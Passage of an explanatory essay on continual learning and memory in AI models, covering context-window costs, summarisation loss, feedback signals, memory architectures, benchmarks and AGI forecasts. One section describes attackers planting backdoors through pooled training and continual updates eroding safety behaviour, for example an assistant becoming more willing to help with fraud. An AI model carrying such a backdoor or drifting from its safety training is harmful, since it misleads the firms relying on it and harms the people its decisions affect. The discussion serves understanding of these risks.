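| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB | 21 GB |

At 890 bytes a token, the cache for a working year would fill about a quarter of one H100's memory. The model reads only a small selection of the cache's entries for each new token, so extending its context from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation per token by only a quarter. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) instead keeps the full cache in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper, and holds less than 7% of it on the AI chip.

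So storage is no longer the main reason an assistant can't keep a year of work in view. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still accepts only one million tokens, about two weeks of the job described above, and models become less reliable as the context window fills. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's previous model's ability to find particular items in a text was stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined visibly beyond that. At one million tokens, that model scored 83.5 out of 100 on this kind of retrieval, compared with 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions closer to real use, the three scored 62.0, 71.7 and 53.8 respectively.

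These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, finding an item in a long record is easier than learning to do a job well by reading that record. The cost of long contexts has fallen so far that the harder problem is now the engineering work of training models to use 24 million tokens well.

### What summaries leave out

Since the context window is limited, many AI agents rely on compaction. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary, the software clears the window, and the model continues from the summary. *When Memories Get Good* treats memory files as functionally the same as compaction, because in both cases a model writes compressed information for a later instance of itself.

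The writer of a summary has to guess which details later work will need. In March, the summary omits a clinic's odd invoice numbers because nobody at the insurance firm will know until October that they are a sign of fraud. Repeated summaries make the loss worse. A year of 24 million tokens fills a one-million-token window 24 times, which requires 23 summaries. If a detail from the first window has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 9% chance of surviving all 23.

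The assistant could recover the invoice numbers by searching the full record, but only if it knew to look for them. No search would find the claims handler's sense of what looks odd, because it was never written down. Dorovatas and colleagues add that summarizing images or other material as text also loses information, and that a store that avoids compression may grow without limit.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) argues that notes cannot replace practice. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each plays for one session and then writes notes for the next. However long the line, he says, no set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first try. At some point the experience has to go into the brain, and he expects the same to be true of many skills that AI will need at work.

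The comparison is most convincing for physical skills, which are hard to put into words. It also depends on the learners being complete beginners. A language model has already read a vast amount about insurance, so it is more like a professional saxophonist who needs notes on how one band plays its songs. Such a player could play well from notes, though perhaps not as well as someone who had rehearsed with the band for a year.

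An assistant with every past claim on file might still judge the next one no better, so even a perfect record would not amount to learning. Models in 2025 also lacked such a record. The essay *Continual Learning* points out that they scored effectively zero for long-term memory storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

A short summary cannot, even in principle, preserve everything in a long and varied record. How much the loss matters depends on the job, and choosing better what to keep is an engineering problem. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that notes will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, as models improve and developers train them explicitly to write and use notes.

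### Judging success without a score

Reinforcement learning works best when each attempt gets a quick, accurate score. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for AI developers, where models learn skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In these environments, a model can attempt the same exercise hundreds of times, and a program can check each result.

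The insurance firm's assistant has nothing like this. Suppose it rejects a claim in March, the customer appeals in July, and the firm settles in September, after the assistant has handled thousands of other claims. To learn from the settlement, the assistant must first determine whether the rejection was a mistake, since the firm may have settled only to avoid legal costs. If it was a mistake, the assistant must then find which of its actions caused it, a problem known as credit assignment. It might have misread the policy, relied on the wrong medical report or failed to ask for a document.

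A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. Customers appeal when the assistant pays too little, but few report being paid too much. If the assistant counted every claim without an appeal as a success, it would gradually learn to overpay.

Businesses do produce some signals that models could learn from. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells software for improving models from their use, gives the example of a customer support assistant. An employee's edit to a suggested reply shows which version the employee preferred, and a customer reopening a case shows that the first answer failed. Datawizz also lists the known hazards, including noisy signals and fitting the model too closely to recent requests.

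Small improvements are hard to learn from results alone because detecting them takes many cases. Suppose that asking for one extra document with an insurance claim raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,600 claims with the request and 1,600 without it. A large insurer could collect that many in weeks, but a lawyer who takes six big cases a year would not see that many in a career.

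This limit applies equally to people and machines, so it cannot explain why people learn better. People get around it by learning from explanations as well as results. The claims handler reads the appeal letter, asks a colleague what went wrong and changes her approach after a single case. A model that reasons well can also read the letter and draw conclusions from it. But developers still need a dependable way to turn those conclusions into lasting improvement, because a model that grades its own work may reinforce mistakes it cannot recognise. Better reasoning should make this engineering problem easier.

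### Why separate weights are expensive

Even if developers solved all these problems and could safely update an assistant's weights every night, each customer would need a separate version of the model, which would be much more expensive to run than a shared one.

To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic for a single request. AI companies therefore use batching, in which the chip fetches the weights once for many users' requests. Singh calculates that an H100 needs about 295 simultaneous requests before the arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights. With one request, it uses about 1/295 of its computing capacity. Patel puts the best batch size for DeepSeek V3 higher, at more than 2,400, because that model uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

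Batching works only when users share the same weights. Patel estimates that one person with a private set might get less than a hundredth of the usual efficiency. At that efficiency, computing that costs $20 a month for a shared assistant would cost more than $2,000 for a private one. A large company whose staff and agents made thousands of requests at once would lose little or no efficiency, so personalised weights would favour big organisations. Very long contexts have a similar drawback, because each user's cache is private and the chip cannot read it once for a whole batch.

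Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights for each customer, would avoid most of this expense. Transformer reports that each set needs only as much storage as a short phone video, but describes the method as unsuitable for large changes in skill. Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-weight model on mathematical text and found that it learned less and forgot more with low-rank adaptation than with ordinary training. That was one test on a small model, and a modest set of extra weights might still be able to hold what an employee learns in a year. In any case, the obstacle to serving separate versions is cost, which falls as chips and software improve.

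### Poisoning and unwanted changes

A company could instead pool every customer's experience into one shared model, which would preserve batching but give each customer some influence over everyone else's assistant. An attacker could submit work designed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Transformer warns that if chat feedback changed the weights directly, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates. Pooling could also leak one firm's confidential information to another.

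Harm can occur without an attacker. Hou and colleagues cite tests in which training a model on a series of new tasks made it worse at following instructions and weakened the safety behaviour its developers had trained into it. An assistant could get better at handling insurance claims while becoming more willing to help with fraud, and the firm might not notice.

Companies guard against such problems by testing a model before they release it. If the weights change every day, those tests apply only to the first day's model. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections, and says he knows of little research on keeping a constantly updated model well behaved. Business customers also value consistency. In *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, argues that fixed weights build trust because what worked yesterday should work today. Gradient Flow's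 *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* concludes that businesses need learning they can inspect and reverse.

These are unsolved engineering problems, but companies can manage some of the risk by updating slowly. Datawizz's product, for instance, tests each update on the kinds of requests customers make, then releases it in stages. But such checks delay learning. If the assistant makes a mistake on Monday and the next approved update is a month away, only a note can stop it from repeating the mistake until then.

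Competition may push companies to accept more risk. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. Patel points out that if models learned mainly from use, a company that delayed a release like that would lose four months of experience, and a rival with a weaker model could use that time to catch up.

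## How far has research on memory and continual learning come?

Researchers can store an AI system's experience in several ways, but they have not yet shown a system improving at a job for months as a person does. Agents that keep a record of earlier tasks start faster on later ones and sometimes do better, although the gains in tests are modest. Some methods that change a model's weights now cause much less forgetting than ordinary training, but most of the evidence comes from small models learning facts. The table lists the five main types of method, which many systems combine.

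| Family | What it stores | When it updates | How the model recalls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, retrieval and skill libraries | Text, records or code outside the model | During or after each task | Software loads entries into the context window | Searches miss useful entries, and errors build up |
| Built-in changing memory | Numbers in a special module | As the model processes text | Automatically | Entries interfere with one another |
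| Test-time training | Changes to weights | While the model works on a task | Automatically | Forgetting, and learning from its own mistakes |
| Sparse updates | Changes to a few weights | When new material arrives | Automatically | Little evidence beyond small models and facts |
| Frequent retraining | Changes to many or all weights | At intervals, from daily to every few months | Automatically | Each round can erode earlier training |

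### Notes, retrieval and skill libraries

Systems that store experience outside the model differ in how much they process it before storing it. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. In the insurance firm, the simplest system would save the full record of each claim. A more advanced one would have the model review the record and add what went wrong. The most advanced would compare many records and write a general rule, such as which clinics' bills need a second check. A skill library similarly stores reusable procedures, such as a tested script for reading one hospital's billing files, which the assistant could run again or adapt.

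These methods work with frozen weights, and people can read, correct or delete what the system has stored. But storing an entry doesn't guarantee that the model will see it again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "functional forgetting" for a common failure in which an entry still exists, but newer or more similar ones push it down the search results. If the software loads only the ten best matches, the model won't see the entry ranked eleventh.

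Storing every record can also make an agent perform worse. Luo and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which unrestricted memory growth harmed performance because errors spread through the stored records. An agent that saves a wrongly decided claim may later retrieve it as a precedent, repeat the mistake and save that too. Outdated entries are hard to filter out because the search software still rates the old version of a rule as relevant after the rule has changed.

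### What agents gain from experience

To find out whether a system learns, researchers can run it twice on the same series of problems, once with everything it has kept from earlier problems and once with a fresh start each time. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this for 12 combinations of model and memory method. They measured how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

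gain = (score with experience − score from a fresh start) / (maximum score − score from a fresh start)

One of their six tasks has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. An agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those 15 that it doesn't need. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned is now wrong. An agent that needs 12 queries when it starts fresh scores 0.2, and if it needs 9 with experience, it scores 0.4. If the maximum score is 1, its gain is 25%, because it improved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8.

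The best system achieved about that on average across the six tasks. The next table gives the average gains for two of the models, with the cost of a run in brackets.

| Memory method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% ($30) | 20.1% ($18) |
| Coding agent that summarises long histories | 23.9% ($39) | 14.6% ($27) |
| Notes that the model rewrites at each step | 18.2% ($32) | 7.8% ($14) |
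| Mem0: extracts memories at each step, retrieves the ten most relevant | Not tested | 20.2% ($18) |
| ACE: updates a playbook after each problem | Not tested | 8.6% ($63) |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using systems built to manage memory. However, one such system, Mem0, matched the full history with the same model at the same cost, and the margins of error are wide. Each series also had only tens of problems, so a model could probably fit most of the history in its context window. The result is therefore little evidence about a year of work, where the full history would no longer fit and some kind of memory system would be necessary.

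Agents often stuck with early wrong conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. On three of the six tasks, even the best system gained almost nothing from experience. Stronger models did not always learn more. With the full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, made a similar comparison in November for machine learning research. Five agents, using models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. They normally had 30 minutes for each problem. A quarter of the way through, agents that had kept their files and conversations led those that started fresh by 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points,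 and only two of the five agents were still ahead.

Much of the early lead probably came from submitting a valid solution sooner. The study's efficiency score averages an agent's best result so far over the whole time limit, counting it as zero until the agent submits a valid solution. Moonshot's Kimi K3 submitted its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience than without it. At 80 points, roughly what Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol typically scored, those 9.2 minutes would add about 25 points to the efficiency score, more than Kimi K3's entire gain of 21.3.

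Working code and familiar files could explain such a head start without any improvement in research skill. Qin and colleagues also gave agents either relevant written insights from earlier tasks, mismatched insights or none. The relevant insights changed how the agents began and searched, but did not consistently improve their final solutions. On the artificial problems, however, four of the five agents had a larger advantage on every later task than on the first, which is some sign that experience was building up.

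A third test, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), looks more like a job. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, has five connected assignments. In one task, a chip engineer reviews a list of bug fixes, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to an older chip, obtains security approval and writes correction notices for customers. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, 27 on average, to reach the next assignment.

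Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, performed best of 17 combinations of model and agent software. With feedback and one chance to revise, it completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 28 tasks. It passed the first assignment in 86% of tasks, and at that rate on the later ones, it would have finished all five in 56 tasks. Later assignments have longer checklists, so the shortfall doesn't necessarily show weak learning. The exam also didn't compare these results with those of agents that started each assignment fresh, so its scores mix learning with general ability.

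Performance depended heavily on the software around the model. The same six models completed an average of 28.2% of assignments in a program called Hermes-Agent but only 16.8% in another, OpenClaw. The two programs differ in more than memory, but a gap that large suggests that developers could still improve agents considerably without changing the models' weights.

### Architectures with a memory that changes during use

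A second approach gives the model a memory made of numbers instead of text. Titans, which Google researchers published in December 2024, adds a small module that updates its own weights as the model processes each token, while the main model stays frozen. *Federated Nested Learning* (2026) gives a simplified version of the update rule:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + η(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

As in attention, each new token has a key, kₜ, and a value, vₜ. The memory S is a grid of numbers that should produce the value when given the key. Before the update, it produces Sₜ₋₁kₜ, so the part in brackets is its error, often called surprise. The number η scales the correction. The memory hardly changes if it already predicts the token's value well.

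Suppose the value is the single number 2, its key is (1, 0), the memory starts at (0, 0) and η is 0.5. The memory produces 0, so the error is 2, and the update changes the memory to (1, 0). Presenting the same pair again changes the memory to (1.5, 0), so its answer is 1.5, closer to the correct 2. The next pair has a value of 0 and an overlapping key, (0.6, 0.8). It changes the memory to (1.23, −0.36), which lowers the answer for the first key from 1.5 to 1.23.

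The memory has a fixed size, so it doesn't grow with the length of the text as a key-value cache does. The drawback is interference, since new entries alter old ones with similar keys. According to *Decision Titan* (2026), Titans adds momentum to the rule, which lets a surprising token keep influencing later updates, and a forgetting gate, which fades old content to make room. The memory can provide extra context to the main model, filter the results of attention or serve as a separate layer.

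Storing a fact in such a memory is easier than retrieving it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which promotes a rival method, tested a small Titans memory on sets of 10 to 50 facts. The memory stored every fact but correctly completed only 0% to 40% of sentences about them, depending on the number of facts. It scored 45% to 85% on multiple-choice questions. A larger memory might do better, but the insurance firm would need its assistant to remember far more than 50 facts.

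Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to several speeds of learning. Its prototype, Hope, has a chain of blocks, each of which adds up the corrections to its weights over a fixed stretch of text and applies them at the end. A block that updated every 100 tokens could pick up today's claims, while one that updated every million tokens preserved older knowledge. This resembles the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex learns slowly.

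IBM reports that Hope predicted text better than a standard model and several alternatives, and did well at finding items in long documents. But the tested versions had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Transformer notes that Google did not test whether Hope could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably only making the model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that it would be enough.

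*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that Hope's updates postpone forgetting but have to fit everything into the same number of weights. It also argues that the updates depend on the current context, so they don't connect new knowledge with old. The paper proposes adding a sleep phase with two stages. First, the system unlocks unused weights in a slow block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned. Then it "dreams", generating practice material and using reinforcement learning to rehearse the new knowledge. The paper reports that sleep helped in tests of learning facts, learning from a few examples and continual learning.

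Most built-in memories follow one fixed rule about what to store, which would be a problem for a business. A medical practice, for example, might want its assistant to use old phone calls to learn when nurses call a doctor, but not to learn the outdated doses mentioned in those calls. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, trained a memory that follows written instructions about what to learn. They tested it on documents full of deliberately false facts, so that correct answers had to come from the documents and not from pretraining. The memory could follow instructions about categories of fact absent from its training, and it ignored unwanted material better than systems that kept the documents in context or retrieved them.

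### Test-time training and self-generated data

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it works on a task. For instance, the insurance firm's assistant could train briefly on predicting the text of a long policy manual, then answer questions about the manual without keeping it in its context window. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an end-to-end version, in which developers train the main model and the later updates together so that the model is prepared for them.

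This amounts to online learning only if the software keeps the changes after the task is over. Otherwise, the assistant starts the next task no better than before. But keeping the changes brings back the usual danger of forgetting, as Dorovatas and colleagues warn for both test-time training and sparse updates. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in a file of notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that once an experience is spread across many weights, developers struggle to trace it, give it an expiry date or delete it.

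A single experience also provides very little to train on. A model can add to this by writing its own training material, such as paraphrases, questions and practice problems. From the appeal letter, the assistant might generate fifty similar claims and practise deciding them. But if it has misunderstood the letter, it will practise the same mistake on every claim.

Another advantage of training a model on its own output, including by reinforcement learning, is that it forgets noticeably less than a model trained on answers from elsewhere. Hou and colleagues explain that outside answers tend to pull a model far from its existing behaviour, which causes severe forgetting. Marek and colleagues' success with self-generated rehearsal fits this explanation.

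Researchers have not yet tried methods that update a model's weights on the tests that most resemble jobs. Asawa and colleagues, Qin and colleagues and *Continual Learning Exam* all kept the weights frozen, so they provide no direct evidence on whether an agent that updates its weights would outperform one that keeps good notes, or on how many successive tasks it would take for the difference to appear.

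### Changing only a few weights

Fine-tuning, or further training on new material, normally changes weights that the model also needs for other things. Sparse methods try to find and change only the few weights that matter for the new material. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, using a model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the model runs four parallel lookups, each finding the 32 slots whose keys match best, and combines the values of those slots.

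A new fact may use thousands of slots, some of which handle grammar or other general tasks. The method therefore updates only the 500 slots that are most specific to the fact. It ranks them with a formula that search engines use to find distinctive words:

score = (uses of this slot / uses of all slots) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

The first part is the slot's share of uses in the new material. In the second, B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 2% of uses in the new material but appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches scores 0.02 × log(1,001/1,001), which is zero, so the method does not update it. A slot that accounts for only 0.4% of uses but appears in 9 ordinary batches scores 0.004 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.018, and is a good candidate for an update.

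Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using a batch of paraphrases for each. They compared sparse updates with ordinary fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation, choosing the best settings for each method. They measured forgetting with a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% after low-rank adaptation and 11% after sparse updates. The model learned at least as many of the new facts with sparse updates as with the other methods. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia, and sparse updates again matched the other methods with much less forgetting.

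When the researchers updated every slot that the new material used, the model forgot more without learning more. Even the 11% loss from selective updates is large for an assistant that has to keep learning. If each further thousand facts caused the same proportional loss, the model would lose about 69% of its score after ten thousand. The loss might level off instead, and developers could combine sparse updates with rehearsal of old material. Lin and colleagues left rehearsal out of their main comparison because they expect it to become impractical as experience accumulates.

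A later replication was less favourable. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion weights and trained it on medical exam questions. Its exam score rose by 2.5 percentage points, while two measures of its other abilities stayed within about a point of where they started. Ordinary fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation raised the exam score more but clearly damaged the model's other abilities. In this case, then, the method reduced forgetting partly by limiting how much the model learned. However, both this study and *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) show that developers can add such memory to a finished model without pretraining a new one.

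Learning a fact is also a much simpler test than learning a job. The claims handler's judgement draws on hundreds of cases and affects how she handles nearly every new one. Nobody yet knows whether an improvement in such judgement would fit into a few hundred slots or would require changes to the general-purpose weights that sparse methods are meant to protect.

### Retraining on data from use

The simplest approach is to retrain a model regularly on records of its work. The scenario *AI 2027* depicts a company doing this weekly at first and later daily. With daily updates, an assistant would need notes about a mistake only until the next update corrected it.

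The cost of retraining from scratch isn't the main obstacle to continual learning. Transformer states that developers must retrain a model on all its old material plus the new, but Hou and colleagues cite a cheaper method that worked for models with 405 million and 10 billion weights. The method raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, and mixes a small amount of the original text into the new. The models learned from large new collections of text with almost no loss of performance on the old.

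Each stage of training after pretraining can undo part of an earlier one. Hou and colleagues argue that developers therefore have to measure forgetting across the whole sequence, not just after each stage. A company that retrained daily would have to repeat these measurements hundreds of times a year.

Businesses can already use Datawizz's product to retrain specialised models on usage data and choose how often to do so. The company's announcement gives no figures for how much the models improve.

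Dorovatas and colleagues recommend combining this approach with notes. Their proposed system would learn quickly by storing experiences in a long-term memory and loading them into context. Whenever it had gathered enough, it would replay those experiences and train the main model on what they had in common. The weights would change rarely, which limits forgetting, and the notes would not have to grow forever. They describe the design as a framework for future research and say building such a system at scale remains largely an open problem.

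### Deployed products and the predictions for 2026

Leading products keep memories across sessions, but according to public descriptions, they do this by storing text rather than changing the model's weights. In January 2026, Transformer reported that Anthropic's Claude saved information from chats in a separate database and consulted it when needed, while its weights stayed frozen. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, describes similar arrangements in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both have set procedures for saving memories and skills but give the agent some freedom to choose what to keep and reuse. Neither source describes a leading product that updates its weights as a customer uses it.

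In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, later predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

It's too early to call Amodei's remark wrong, because he gave no date and a problem that is easier than it looks can still take years to solve. Douglas did give a date, and with less than a month of 2026 left, the public evidence is against him. In the November study, agents with experience started sooner but finished hardly any better than agents without it, and the best-known products still relied on notes. However, Douglas didn't define "satisfying", and someone who only wanted agents to reuse their files and avoid repeating set-up work could argue that he was right.

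None of the three agent tests included the newer models GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic may have unpublished methods. A fair test of Douglas's prediction would compare the newest models with and without their accumulated experience on hundreds of connected tasks, and measure whether the performance gap kept growing.

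## Is weak learning the main obstacle to AGI?

If agents still improve little over months of experience, how much that matters depends on how much of a job relies on such improvement. In 2025 Patel argued that most of it does. Others replied that models had worse problems, that learning would improve gradually like other abilities, or that fixing it would not be enough for AGI. Since then, the best models have become able to learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person, but nobody has yet shown one getting steadily better at a job.

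### Patel's argument and his two bets

Patel made his case in June 2025 on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his own production work, using models to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. These short tasks, with text as both input and output, should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten.

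Patel's main complaint was that the models stayed at five. A human editor might also start at five, but would notice many small things about what the audience likes and gradually adjust. He concluded that employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. A user who wants a better result from a model can only rewrite its instructions, which Patel compared to teaching the saxophone by leaving notes for one beginner after another.

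Models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them and explained why, its suggestions became useful. The model lost these gains when the session ended. Summarizing the session didn't solve the problem. Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement to a program because the summary had left out the reason for it.

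Sholto Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken had told Patel that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stopped, by collecting data on each kind of task. Patel thought that in such a world less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He also gave two dates at which he would accept an even bet:

- **2028** for AI that does a small firm's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including tracking down receipts and emailing people for missing invoices.
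- **2032** for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

Patel's tax date had little to do with learning on the job. He expected long computer tasks to be hard to train for, because a model might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and because there is no collection of recorded computer use as large as the text on the internet. For the 2032 date, he saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models, but noted that the first GPT model had come out only about seven years earlier. He was uncertain enough that he still called superintelligent AI in 2028 plausible. By November 2026 he had come to think that automated research might get around the problem.

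Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that Patel had hardly begun to try the alternatives. If a model writes well after seeing a few rewritten paragraphs, a user can save such paragraphs and load them at the start of every session. The user can also explain an improvement to a program in a code comment, which the model will see before changing anything. A model can search millions of stored tokens, write its own tools and retry a task from exactly the same starting state, which a saxophone student cannot do. Employers spend years training some staff but rarely put that much effort into adapting a model, partly because a better one will soon replace it. Mowshowitz leaned towards the earlier side of both bets.

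His remedies should work well for preferences that a few examples can show. They help less when nobody knows which examples matter, as with the clinic whose odd invoice numbers turned out months later to be a sign of fraud. In later tests by Asawa and colleagues, agents with their full history in view achieved at most about a quarter of the possible improvement, which also supports Patel on this point.

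### Building skills one at a time

In December 2025 Patel added an argument based on AI companies' spending. They were paying for environments where models could practice one office skill after another, though people don't rehearse every program they might need before starting work. He argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn as people do, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't.

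Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model for this would be easy to train. Patel didn't dispute that, but he objected that someone would have to build a training process for the way her lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task. A job involves a hundred such judgements a day, and they change from one day to the next.

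The biologist's slides are better evidence than the companies' spending. A company could expect human-like learning by 2029 and still pay for Excel training now, because a model that can use Excel earns money in the meantime. It is also more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of the model learn it separately, as Patel acknowledged. The companies are also betting that enough of this training will improve general problem-solving. Their spending shows that they still needed this training, but it is weak evidence of how long they will need it.

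Patel expected an early form of continual learning in 2026 and thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years, which fits his earlier date of 2032. He didn't expect learning to be the last obstacle. He predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on it and be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that they would not have automated all knowledge work and people would have discovered some other missing ability.

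### Sutskever's claim about generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem goes deeper than memory. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". Generalising means applying what one has learned to unfamiliar situations.

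Calcalist reports that Sutskever compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but at little else. He suggested that companies encourage this narrow skill by designing their training with tests in mind. People need fewer examples than models and learn more robustly, which he described as "better machine learning, period". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he also predicted that scaling models up a hundredfold would help but would not transform what they can do.

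If he is right, a better memory won't be enough. Suppose the insurance firm's assistant remembers perfectly that a certain hospital sends every bill twice. Then a clinic with the same owner starts sending its bills twice too, but with a different invoice number on each copy. The claims handler would probably suspect the same fault. An assistant that generalised badly would apply its rule only to the hospital and pay the clinic twice.

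The evidence since then is mixed. Models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, whose solutions could not have been in their training data. A student who had only drilled old competition questions could not do that. But mathematics is also where models have had the most practice with checkable answers, and Patel still finds GPT-6 unable to edit his videos. If models generalise well in fields they have practised heavily but poorly in others, that would explain both results.

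### Ten abilities and a zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* offers a way to compare weak learning with a model's other shortcomings. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a lower standard than matching skilled people at virtually all cognitive work. They score AI on ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human mental tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The score isn't intended to predict which jobs AI could do.

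| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain a scientific or historical fact | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a detail in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
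| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Answer from memory without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotate a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read or calculate quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

To test memory storage, an examiner gives the model something to remember, such as the names of several cartoon aliens, a 3,000-word story, a made-up cipher or a rule about how to sign emails. After the model has had the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experience, the examiner opens a new session, turns off external tools and checks what the model remembers. Four of the ten points are for linking things together, three for recalling the gist and three for exact recall.

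The zeros partly reflect the rules of the test, which leave unclear whether a product's saved notes count as an external tool. With notes, a current model could probably remember the cipher and the rule about emails, but that would not show that it could learn a job. Remembering the names of aliens for two days is much easier than developing the claims handler's judgement.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for using long context windows and document searches to make up for missing memory. They argue that this makes systems seem more general than they are and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system that scored 90 overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

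GPT-5 was 43 points short of AGI. Its largest single shortfall was 10 points for memory storage, but it also lost 7 points for speed and 6 each for working memory, retrieval and vision. On this measure, weak learning was far from the only obstacle in 2025.

Khoja and Hiscott considered weak learning the hardest obstacle, but thought overcoming it would take a breakthrough comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, not to the much larger change that came with pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had a similar reaction to Patel's essay, which Zvi quotes. Buterin thought this was the kind of limitation that holds until someone discovers a trick, as happened when developers applied reinforcement learning to written-out reasoning.

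Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Perfect scores on the other nine abilities total 90, so a model would need more than half the memory points to score above 95. In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models had no official score.

### Learning unfamiliar games

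One of the reasoning points GPT-5 missed was for adaptation. In that test, the model has to sort cards by an unstated rule, learning only whether each choice was right, and notice when the rule changes. Newer models have improved greatly on a harder problem of the same kind.

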